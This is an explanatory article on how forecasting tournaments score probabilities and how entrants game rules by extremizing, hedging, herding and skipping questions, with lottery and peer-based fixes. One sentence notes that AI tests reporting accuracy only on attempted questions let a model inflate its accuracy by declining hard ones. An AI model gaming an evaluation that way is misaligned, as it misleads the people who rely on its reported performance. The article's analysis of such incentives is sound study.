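# Scoring incentives and strategic answering in forecasting tournaments, and what they teach about grading AI systems that can abstain

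## How forecasts are scored and how tournaments turn scores into rewards

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people or computer programs give probabilities for future events. An organizer writes questions with a checkable answer and a closing date ("Will the prime minister leave office before 1 May?"), entrants submit a number between 0% and 100%, and once the outcome is known, a formula turns each forecast into a score. The scores determine who gets money, a place on a leaderboard or a title. Organizers mostly want honest probabilities that somebody can act on, while entrants want the reward. How far these aims agree depends on the rules.

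Well before there were online tournaments, Brier (1950), at the US Weather Bureau, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. His paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove the temptation, and many tournaments still use it.

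### The main tournaments and platforms

Much of the evidence comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE). IARPA, a research agency within the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, set it up to find better ways of collecting and combining probability judgments. Six teams competed from 2011 to 2015 on hundreds of questions about geopolitical events, and the Good Judgment Project won (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). IARPA (2017) released millions of forecasts from the project. The project gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of "superforecaster", which came with bragging rights and a paid trip to a conference (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*).

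The company Good Judgment now runs Good Judgment Open, a public site where anyone can forecast, explain their reasoning and compare their accuracy with the crowd's. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) write in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the company draws new superforecasters from the site's top 2%, so a high rank can have value beyond the site.

Metaculus, founded in 2015, is an online platform that collects forecasts from thousands of people, publishes a combined forecast and runs tournaments with cash prizes. The cup it opened in August has a $5,000 prize pool (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots in the summer 2026 round, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant.

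Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions and ranks the submitted models by how well they predict data it has kept back. Recruiters use the rankings to find people to hire. Witkowski and colleagues describe a yearly Kaggle contest in which entrants give a probability for every possible pairing in March Madness, the US college basketball tournament.

### Scoring one question

Take a question with two possible outcomes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and somebody who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used here.)

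The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0, for a forecast that gave the actual outcome 100%. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not.

The log and Brier scores diverge at extreme probabilities. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. Under the log score, the move gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. Under the Brier score, the move worsens the score by 0.018 if the event does not happen. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity, but Metaculus limits the penalty by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on such questions.

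Both scores are proper. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The expected score, by the forecaster's own lights, is

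p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so the forecaster cannot change it. The squared gap (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only at q = p. For the log score, the expected value is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive below q = p and negative above it, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster honestly reports p.

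The Brier formula also shows that the incentive to be honest is weak near the truth, since a report that is 10 percentage points off adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty. MacKay (2025) shows in *Who has the best probabilities?* that luck can outweigh this penalty. If every event has a 50% chance, a forecaster who is 10 points off each time still has about a 16% chance, over 100 questions, of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. The remaining term, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for a coin flip and under 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance, so even a perfectly informed forecaster scores worse on more uncertain questions.

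Many reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. An example from the Metaculus page is "your score equals the probability you gave to the correct outcome", applied to whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast is one in six, about 17%. The table below shows the average scores for three possible forecasts over the six faces, with the Brier column calculated from the formula above.

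| Report for "six" | Probability given to what happened (higher is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 | 0.153 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.139 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 | 0.157 |

Under the naive rule, 5% beats the honest 17%, and 0% would do better still, at 0.83. This is because the expected score, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), is a straight line in q, so its highest point is at one end. Forecasters therefore maximize their expected score by reporting 0% for any event they think less likely than not and 100% for any they think more likely than not. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows the same thing for the "linear" score, the distance between forecast and outcome, which equals one minus the score under this rule.

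### From the question score to the total

A tournament combines question scores into a total, by adding them, averaging them or comparing them with other entrants' scores, and then converts the total into a reward such as a payment, rank, prize or title. The proof above covers only the score on one question. An organizer can use a proper scoring rule and still give entrants a reason to misreport, because the total or the reward may not preserve properness.

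If everybody answers the same fixed list of questions, the sum of their proper scores is also proper, because each forecast affects only its own term. If entrants choose their own questions and are scored on the average, honest reporting is still the best policy on every question they answer, but they have a reason to avoid uncertain questions, where p(1 − p) is largest. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

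Relative scores compare an entrant with the other entrants or with a crowd forecast (the combined forecast of all entrants, or a market price used in its place). Metaculus's Peer score, for example, is 100 times the average difference between an entrant's log score and each other entrant's on the same question, so the scores of all entrants sum to zero. Subtracting other entrants' scores keeps a proper score proper as long as the entrant cannot influence what the others report.

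Dividing a proper score by a reference score can make it improper. Weather forecasters often use a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a simple reference forecast, such as the share of days on which it rained. If that share comes from the same days the forecaster is judged on, the outcomes affect the divisor, and the skill score is generally no longer proper. The effect shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, a result that Gneiting and Raftery credit to Murphy.

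The trouble in such cases is that a mistake counts for more under one outcome than under the other. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that multiplying any strictly proper score by a factor that depends on the outcome makes it improper. With the Brier score the size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Let the score count with weight a if the event happens and weight b if it does not. The expected score is then a·p(1 − q)² + b·(1 − p)q², and it is lowest at

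q = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

With equal weights this is just p. With unequal weights it can be a long way off, and Sempere and Lawsen found a case on Good Judgment Open, where the total for a single question is an average of Brier scores over the time it stays open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise will not happen at all during the question's one-year run. If it happens, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole average. If it does not, they are 2 weeks out of 52. So a = 1 and b = 2/52, and the best report for the first two weeks is 74%, from somebody who believes 10%. Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the whole scheduled period and entering zeros for the time after an early close. (The price is a puzzling experience for users, who call an event correctly and get a small score for it.)

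### From the total to the reward

Paying forecasters in proportion to their total score under a proper scoring rule keeps honest reporting optimal for those who are risk-neutral, meaning they want only the most money on average. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that such a rule need not be proper for risk-averse forecasters. A risk-averse forecaster paid by Brier score has some reason to shade their forecast towards 50%, where the payment is the same whatever happens.

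Most tournaments do not pay in proportion to score. MacKay describes a weather forecaster who gets a bonus when the Brier score passes a threshold. The bonus is a nonlinear function of a proper score, and such functions are generally improper. A prize for the winner alone also depends on passing a threshold, this one set by the other entrants, and it can reward exaggerated forecasts. Metaculus divides its prize pool in proportion to the square of each entrant's summed Peer scores, with nothing for a negative sum. It calls this rule "essentially proper" provided the tournament has enough independent questions. With few questions, the rule favors gambling, because squaring makes a large score worth more than two scores half its size.

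Rewards can also come from outside the scoring system. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study forecasts that earn a proper score and also trigger a decision the forecaster cares about, such as approval of a project. Honest reporting is the forecaster's best strategy only if the approval reward is a straight-line function of the reported probability. They prove that when perfect screening is attainable, the approval rule that would serve everyone best never has that form.

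### What entrants do in response

*Extremizing* is reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than one believes. For example, a player who gives a team a 55% chance of winning might enter 100% because only a lucky result can still bring first place. Players often did this in the York mathematics department's football tournaments, which MacKay describes. After the department switched from Brier to log scores, some players entered 100% near the end, were wrong, and finished with a score of minus infinity.

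*Aggregate extremizing* is a statistical step in which an organizer pushes a crowd's average forecast towards 0 or 1 after the forecasts are in. Unlike the strategic extremizing that shares its name, it doesn't involve any entrant misreporting a forecast. Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, in a passage that Sempere and Lawsen quote, describes raising a 70% forecast to perhaps 85% and lowering a 30% forecast to 15%.

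*Hedging* means protecting a lead by reporting a probability closer to the rivals' forecasts or to 50% than one's actual belief. While leading York's first tournament, MacKay hedged by entering much more cautious probabilities for the last few games than the calculated ones. Meteorologists use the word more broadly. Jolliffe and Stephenson count any report that differs from the forecaster's belief as hedging, which would include extremizing. The narrow sense is more useful for tournaments because leaders and stragglers have opposite reasons to misreport.

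*Herding* is moving one's forecast towards the crowd's, or copying it outright. The runner-up in that York tournament, MacKay's head of department, had submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds throughout, and lost by 0.002. Herding need not be dishonest, because someone who knows nothing about a question may sincerely think the crowd's forecast is the best available. But the organizer learns nothing new from a copied forecast, so Metaculus hides the crowd forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions.

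*Selective answering* is choosing which questions to answer in order to improve one's score. For example, a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 might skip a question they know to be a coin flip, because its expected score of 0.25 would worsen their average. One remedy is *imputation*, which assigns a score to unanswered questions by rule. Metaculus assigns a Peer score of 0, the average across entrants, while Sempere and Lawsen suggest scoring absent forecasters as if they had given the crowd's median. Another remedy is to reward *coverage*, the share of questions, or of the time a question is open, for which an entrant has an active forecast. Someone who first forecasts halfway through a question's open period has 50% coverage on it. Selective answering differs from *abstention*, which is declining to answer a question one has been asked, as when a language model replies "I don't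 know". Abstention needs its own scoring rules.

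## Proofs and simulations of contests that reward the highest score

In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two entrants forecast a single event, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. One entrant (here called Ann) believes the event has an 80% chance, and the other (Ben) believes 90%. If both report honestly, Ben is closer if the event happens, so Ann wins only if it does not, which she gives a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she gives an 80% chance. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.02 but quadruples her chance of winning.

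When only the highest score wins, an entrant who reports the true probability may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50% and three entrants report 10%, 50% and 90%. One of the outer forecasts is always closest to the outcome, so the entrant who reports 50% can never win. That entrant would win half the time by reporting 0% or 100% instead.

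On questions with a numeric answer, a slightly dishonest report can raise an entrant's chance of winning. Suppose everyone knows that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and three entrants all report the honest midpoint, 0.5. Each wins a third of the time. Witkowski and colleagues point out that an entrant who moves to just below 0.5 wins whenever the number is lower than that report, which is almost half the time.

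Most forecasters presumably care about both their score and winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model two forecasters whose utility mixes a proper score with a bonus for ranking first. They find that a forecaster who wants to beat the other should typically exaggerate their probability toward 0 or 1. They consider both honest and competitive rivals.

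Even a small bonus for winning can give Ann a reason to exaggerate. If she knows Ben's forecast, reporting just above 90% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.01 and raises her chance of winning by 0.6. She therefore benefits from exaggerating if a win is worth more to her than 1/60 of a point of Brier score. Her incentive would usually be weaker if she had to guess Ben's forecast.

Competition can make well-calibrated forecasters appear overconfident, even though the events they consider 80% likely happen 80% of the time. A decision maker who takes their reports at face value can appear overconfident too. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who adjusts properly for the forecasters' exaggeration can still be well calibrated, but this requires knowing how competitive the forecasters are.

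### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, meaning one where the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner, can be strictly truthful. In a strictly truthful contest, honesty always gives an entrant a better chance of winning than any other report. With one yes-or-no question and the rivals' forecasts fixed, a forecast can have only four results: the entrant wins either way, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it does not, or never wins. An entrant might believe any of infinitely many probabilities, so many different forecasts must lead to the same result, and the entrant has no reason to pick the honest one among them. Adding questions increases the number of possible results, but it remains finite. The proof does not establish how much an entrant can gain by lying, which depends on the contest.

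Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasts. Under the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), entrant i out of n entrants wins a one-question contest with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average R of the other entrants)

Here R is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how they score against the rest. The chances always add up to 1. Subtracting the others' scores keeps a proper score proper, so forecasters have the best chance of winning when they report honestly. Ann's chances against Ben, who reports 90%, are as follows.

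| Ann's report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

A simpler lottery that divided each entrant's score by the sum of all scores, instead of using subtraction, would be improper for the same reason as the weather forecasters' skill score. Ann could then raise her chance from 52.5% to 52.9% by reporting 75%.

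A lottery for a single prize also works for risk-averse entrants, because anyone who would rather win than lose wants the highest chance of winning. But skill adds very little to that chance, which under ELF can't exceed 2/n for any of the n entrants. In a field of 100, somebody who gave 100% to the right answer while all the others gave it 0% would win 2% of the time. With a $5,000 prize, that chance is worth $100 on average, compared with $50 for a ticket in an ordinary raffle. Sempere and Lawsen, who also suggest lotteries, note that entrants have little reason to work on their forecasts if a better score raises their chance of winning too little, and have reason to exaggerate again if it raises it too much.

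For a single question and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no strictly truthful contest can pick the better forecaster more often than ELF without sometimes favoring the worse one. They also show that, under similar conditions, no strictly truthful contest can reliably favor the forecaster with the better expected log score, because log scores have no lower limit.

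I-ELF, proposed for contests with many questions, holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. Better forecasters have better odds in every lottery, so the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of independent questions grows. Entrants still do best by reporting their true beliefs, as long as they regard the questions as unrelated.

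The more accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% slowly as the number of questions grows. Suppose every question has a true probability of 80%, which Ann reports, while Ben always says 90%. Ann wins 50.5% of the lotteries, and by a rough calculation she needs about 16,000 questions to have a 90% chance of finishing ahead of him. If the better total score won instead, and both still reported honestly, about 100 questions would be enough.

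Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of questions I-ELF needs grows at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of entrants. In their hardest case, one entrant is always right and all the others are always wrong. The good entrant has only a 2/n chance of winning each lottery, and with so many bad entrants, one of them is likely to win more lotteries than the good entrant by luck.

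They propose a different lottery, based on the multiplicative weights algorithm from machine learning. Each entrant's chance of winning is proportional to e^(η × total score), where η is a small number that the organizer chooses. When η is small enough, the chance of winning changes almost linearly with the score on any one question, so honesty is nearly optimal. More exactly, the report that maximizes an entrant's chance of winning is always within 4η of the probability they believe.

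Frongillo and colleagues measure a forecaster's inaccuracy by the average squared gap between their beliefs and the true probabilities. Their lottery needs on the order of log(n)/ε² questions to pick somebody within ε of the best on this measure. No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even when all entrants are honest. But the constant is large. The table shows how many questions their formulas require for a 95% chance of picking somebody within 0.1 of the best.

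| Rule | 100 entrants | 10,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| I-ELF | 444,000 | 68 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 258,000 |
| Highest total score, if everyone were honest | 1,500 | 2,400 |

These guarantees cover the worst case, and a real contest might need far fewer questions. But a margin of 0.1 is generous. A forecaster who says 50% to everything when the true probability is always 80% has an average squared gap of 0.09, which counts as within 0.1 of perfect. A margin of 0.01 would multiply every figure in the table by 100. In a contest of ordinary size, the multiplicative-weights lottery gives all entrants nearly the same chance of winning. With η set for the table's margin and 100 questions, the best entrant could never be more than 1.3 times as likely to win as the worst.

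All these guarantees assume independent questions. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which every event has the same probability, either 25% or 75%, and nobody can know in advance which. The correct forecast for each event is 50%. Yet in a long contest, someone who forecasts 50% throughout will almost always lose to one of two rivals, one forecasting 25% throughout and the other 75%, because all the questions depend on the same unknown. The multiplicative-weights lottery still works when the links are weaker, such as those between elections in the same state, but the number of questions it needs grows with the square of the number of linked events. If questions were linked in groups of ten, it would need about a hundred times as many.

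In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition has ever used either kind of lottery. They attribute this partly to the randomness. An organizer would have to tell the entrant with the best score that someone else had won the draw.

### Whether many questions restore honesty

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is not strictly true that honesty is the best strategy in a contest with many questions. Many people in the field have believed that it is, and the paper quotes the mathematician David Aldous, who wrote that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest.'" If a long list of questions did make exaggeration pointless, organizers might not need lotteries.

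In their counterexample, each event has a true probability of either 10% or 90%. One forecaster knows which, and the others know nothing, so their honest forecast is always 50%. With one question and one rival, both forecasters exaggerate. The informed forecaster reports 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the true probability, and the rival picks 0% or 100% at random. The informed forecaster wins 70% of the time.

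With many questions, the informed forecaster has a large expected lead and can protect it by hedging. Monroe and colleagues prove that with 32 or more questions, reporting 70% where the truth is 90% (and 30% where it is 10%) wins more often than any nearly honest set of forecasts. Against rivals who say 50%, honest forecasts lose if more than 30% of the questions turn out the unlikely way. Hedging raises that threshold to 40%, so the hedged forecasts win whenever the honest ones would and in some other cases too. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game down when it is ahead.

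The size of the gain can be calculated with the binomial distribution, which gives the following chances of winning against a single rival who always says 50%.

| Number of questions | Honest leader (90%) | Hedging leader (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.9% | 99.3% |
| 32 | 99.92% | 99.999% |

The hedge is worthwhile over 10 questions. Over 32, it raises the leader's chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point and worsens the leader's expected Brier score by 0.04 on every question. It would be worthwhile only if the leader valued a win at about 50 points of average Brier score, whereas a sixtieth of a point was enough for Ann. The old belief is therefore wrong as a theorem, but in this example the incentive to misreport nearly disappears as questions are added.

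Rivals trying to win would not forecast 50% either. Monroe and colleagues prove that their contest has no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly honest. They expect the weak forecasters to exaggerate and the strong one to hedge, but nobody has worked out the equilibrium for more than two questions.

However, they also prove that two forecasters will both be nearly honest if the match is close and uncertain enough. Roughly, each must put their own chance of winning between 20% and 80%, and the difference between their total scores must have a standard deviation above 4. A further technical condition makes ties negligible. In a close match, a small gain in score adds about the same to the chance of winning whether the forecaster is slightly ahead or slightly behind, so maximizing that chance is nearly the same as maximizing the expected score. When a forecaster is far ahead or far behind,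 a small change in score hardly affects their chance of winning, and the spread of possible scores matters more.

Monroe and colleagues consider these conditions realistic, but the one on uncertainty is hard to meet. If the gap between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, the total gap reaches a standard deviation of 4 only after 400 questions. The remaining distortion shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many. If one forecaster is even slightly better, a long enough contest stops being close.

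The proof covers only two forecasters. In a larger field, even a very good forecaster has to beat the best of all the other scores, which makes everyone something of an underdog. Monroe and colleagues therefore conjecture that skilled entrants in real contests will exaggerate, and they cite a Kaggle winner who optimized for rank. They suggest revealing less on the leaderboard during a contest, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport.

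### How often the best forecaster wins

Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate how much entrants gain by distorting their forecasts in contests of realistic size. In one simulation, entrants give probability distributions for five numeric questions. A perfect predictor, who knows the exact distribution behind each question, competes with 30 others who estimate it with errors. Finishing in the top three counts as winning.

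| Perfect predictor's strategy | Chance of a top-three place |
|---|---|
| Honest on all five questions | 13.5% |
| Best distortion found on one question | 16.2% |
| Best distortion found on two questions | 17.3% |

Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated contests and has a random error of about half a percentage point, so the advantage of distorting answers is real, but the difference between distorting one answer and distorting two may be due to chance. Drawing three of the 31 names at random would give everyone a 9.7% chance. In such a short contest, perfect knowledge adds about 4 percentage points to that chance, and lying about two answers adds about 4 more. The gain from distorting a single answer was much smaller in contests with about ten questions.

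In their simulated contest with ten yes-or-no questions, 35 entrants competed for the top five places. Ten were skilled and honest, with small errors. Another ten were equally skilled but pushed every forecast somewhat toward 0% or 100%. Five more, also skilled, changed only the forecast closest to 50%, moving it at random to 0% or 100%. The last ten were unskilled, with errors up to four times as large. Over 10,000 runs, the five who changed a single forecast reached the top five most often, and the skilled and honest entrants did so least often, behind even the unskilled.

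A long contest did not always help either. In a simulation with 30 numeric questions and 100 entrants, an entrant who knew the true distribution reached the top five about 10% of the time. The rate was about 15% both for skilled entrants who were overconfident on five of the questions and for unskilled entrants who put the center of their distributions in the wrong place without trying to game the contest. These figures depend on the mix of entrants that Sempere and Lawsen chose, and all 30 questions had the same true distribution.

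The unskilled entrants' success is an example of what Aldous called "a prediction tournament paradox" in a paper of that title. As Srinivasan and colleagues describe it, weaker forecasters can beat the strongest by pure luck, even when everybody is honest, because some of their errors happen to fall in the direction of the outcomes.

The effect is much stronger in a large field. In a version of MacKay's coin-flip example with 100 questions, the perfect forecaster faces 50 rivals instead of one, all of them always 10 points off, with each erring up or down at random. Some rivals will almost certainly be lucky, and the perfect forecaster finishes first in fewer than one contest in a thousand, while picking the winner at random would give them a 1 in 51 chance. With 1,000 questions, the perfect forecaster wins about 96% of the time. Asking more questions therefore reduces the effect of luck,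 but a larger field requires more of them, and few tournaments ask a thousand.

### Scoring entrants against their best peers

WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd) is a newer attempt to reduce the role of luck without a lottery. Srinivasan and colleagues start from the observation that a yes-or-no outcome is a very noisy guide to an event's probability. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who sensibly forecast 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88. WOMAC might instead compare that forecast with a reference forecast of 4%, which would give a score of 0.0004.

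WOMAC builds the reference forecast for one entrant on one question from the forecasts of other entrants. It finds those who were most accurate on the remaining questions, judged by the outcomes, and averages their forecasts for the question at hand. Averaging roughly the top 5% of forecasters worked best in the data that Srinivasan and colleagues examined. The entrant's score on the question is the squared distance between their forecast and the reference forecast. The entrant with the lowest total score wins, with no random draw.

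The argument that this encourages honesty is indirect. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if an organizer could score entrants against the true probabilities, honesty would be an equilibrium under fairly broad assumptions about how forecasters' errors are distributed. This is consistent with the theorem about deterministic contests, because that theorem is about whether honesty is strictly best whatever the rivals do, while an equilibrium requires only that honesty be best when the others are honest too. WOMAC replaces the unknown true probabilities with an estimate, and they do not prove that honesty is still an equilibrium when entrants are scored against that estimate.

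One worry is that entrants would start predicting one another instead of the event. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that real outcomes decide which peers count toward the reference forecast, so an entrant should expect it to be a good estimate of the truth. That seems right when the best forecasters have much the same information. It is less convincing when an entrant knows something the others do not, because using that knowledge would move their forecast away from the reference and worsen their score.

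The statistical case for WOMAC is stronger. Srinivasan and colleagues tested it on a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, using the 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. They scored everybody on a random set of 5 to 40 questions, then checked how well those scores predicted the same people's Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC scores were better predictors than ordinary Brier scores. The same was true for 304 forecasters on 58 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, an IARPA program. But both groups had made their forecasts under other rules, so neither test shows how people would behave if WOMAC decided the prize.

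### Whether exaggeration harms the crowd forecast

An organizer who only wants a good crowd forecast might not mind some exaggeration. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) analyzes a contest won by the closest estimate of an unknown quantity. Each forecaster has one piece of shared information and one piece of private information. The forecasters exaggerate their private information to stand out, and in the model this makes their average forecast more accurate than the average of honest forecasts.

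Exaggerating private information can improve the average forecast because a simple average of honest forecasts gives shared information too much weight. Suppose nine forecasters each see the same shared clue and one private clue, all equally reliable. Honest forecasters weight their two clues equally, so the shared clue gets half the weight in the average. An ideal forecast would weight all ten clues equally, giving the shared one only a tenth. When forecasters exaggerate their private clues, the shared clue's weight in the average falls closer to a tenth.

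Witkowski and colleagues answer that organizers can use methods such as aggregate extremizing, which consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest forecasts. This is reasonable, but they do not compare such methods, applied to honest forecasts, with an average of strategic ones. The 2013 result is also about estimates of a quantity, so it does not directly cover contests like Ann and Ben's, where entrants exaggerate probabilities to win on a yes-or-no outcome. An organizer who extremizes the average decides how far to push it toward 0 or 1 and can check that choice against past questions. But the organizer cannot see how much entrants have exaggerated, and extremizing on top of their exaggeration may make the crowd forecast too extreme.

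## Calculations of when skipping a question or copying the crowd pays

How much an honest forecaster can gain by choosing which questions to answer depends on how the organizer combines question scores into a total. The calculations below mostly use the Brier score, where lower is better. They assume the forecaster knows the true probability and reports it, except when skipping a question or copying the crowd because they know nothing about it.

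### Averaging the Brier score

Suppose a tournament ranks people by their average Brier score over the questions they answered. Someone who reports a true probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), so answering helps only if that score is below their current average. For a forecaster averaging 0.16, the break-even points are 20% and 80%, because 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Sempere and Lawsen prove more generally that such a forecaster should skip every question whose probability lies between their break-even points, even when they know that probability exactly.

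An honest forecast between 40% and 60% will worsen this person's average of 0.16 whatever happens, because its score will be higher than 0.4², which is 0.16. A forecast of 45%, for example, scores 0.2025 at best.

Skipping some questions also makes it worthwhile to skip more. Suppose the true probabilities on a long list of questions range evenly from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who answers all of them averages 0.167. If they answer only those below 21% or above 79%, they average 0.091, which moves the break-even points to about 10% and 90%. Repeating this leads the forecaster to answer only the surest question on the list. An organizer can require a minimum number of answers, but forecasters then do best by answering the surest questions until they reach the minimum.

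Forecasters can also find sure questions by waiting. Lewis (2023), in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, points out that a forecaster can get arbitrarily close to a perfect Brier score by waiting until the day before a question closes and, if the event has not happened yet, putting 100% on "no". AI tests that report accuracy only on attempted questions have a similar weakness, since a model can raise its accuracy by declining the hard ones.

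### Averaging the edge over the crowd

Subtracting the crowd's score removes the advantage of easy questions. If the true probability is p and the crowd forecast is c, the crowd's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The forecaster's is p(1 − p), so their expected edge over the crowd is

(c − p)²

A coin flip no longer costs anything in itself. All that matters is how far the crowd is from the truth.

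If the tournament ranks people by their average edge, a forecaster should skip every question where the expected edge is below their own average. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to average more than 0.05. A forecaster with an average edge of 0.05 should skip any question where the crowd is within 22 percentage points of the true probability. For example, if the crowd says 5% and the true probability is 25%, they should skip the question and leave the crowd's error uncorrected.

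Correcting the crowd gains a forecaster especially little when the crowd is confident. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that the event will not happen. Reporting 0% beats the crowd's score by only 0.0025. (They print 0.00125, half of what the formula gives.) Lewis describes a crowd at 2% when the right probability is 8%. Correcting it beats the crowd's score by 0.0036 on average, but the forecaster will score worse than the crowd 92% of the time.

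The log score rewards such corrections more. Changing a forecast from 2% to a true 8% raises the expected log score by 0.053, about two-thirds of the gain from changing 40% to a true 60%. Under the Brier score, the first gain is less than a tenth of the second. An organizer who cares about rare events therefore has a reason to prefer the log score, though ranking people by their average score still gives them a reason to skip questions.

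An average edge also depends on who else is answering. Lewis finds that political questions on Good Judgment Open tend to attract weaker forecasters than technical ones, which makes the crowd easier to beat. A mediocre forecaster who answers only political questions can therefore have a larger average edge than a better one who doesn't. An average over a few questions is also mostly luck, as Metaculus found when it tried ranking people by average Peer score.

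### Adding up the edge

If the tournament adds up each entrant's edge instead of averaging it, answering any question with a positive expected edge helps. The forecaster who knew that the crowd's 5% should be 0% now gains slightly by saying so. But a sum also rewards answering more questions. Someone with an edge of 0.01 on each of 200 questions finishes ahead of someone with an edge of 0.05 on each of 20, although the second person is probably the better one to ask about any single question.

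Whether a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should copy the crowd depends on the benchmark. Copying earns exactly zero, the same as skipping the question, when the benchmark is the crowd forecast's own score, but it can earn a positive score when the benchmark is the average of the other entrants' scores, as in Metaculus's Peer score.

The reason is an identity about averages. Let the others' forecasts be p₁, p₂ and so on, with mean m, and let the outcome y be 1 or 0. Each error, pᵢ − y, is the sum of (pᵢ − m) and (m − y). Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y). The cross terms average to zero, because the deviations from a mean always cancel out. What remains is

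average of (pᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The forecasters' average Brier score is worse than the crowd mean's by exactly the variance of their forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for weighted averages too.

Suppose three people forecast 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.337. The mean forecast, 0.5, scores 0.250. Somebody who copies the mean therefore beats the average score by 0.087, which is the variance of the three forecasts. The gain would be the same if the event had not happened, because the variance does not depend on the outcome. Under the log score, the gain depends on the outcome (0.18 if the event happens and 0.32 if it does not),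 but it is never negative.

Sempere and Lawsen state as a theorem that a forecaster who wants a good relative score should enter the average crowd forecast rather than leave a question blank, even if they know nothing about the question. The theorem holds for their definition of relative score, which compares a forecaster's score with the average of the others' scores. One line of the printed proof instead subtracts the crowd forecast's score, which would make the gain from entering the crowd forecast zero.

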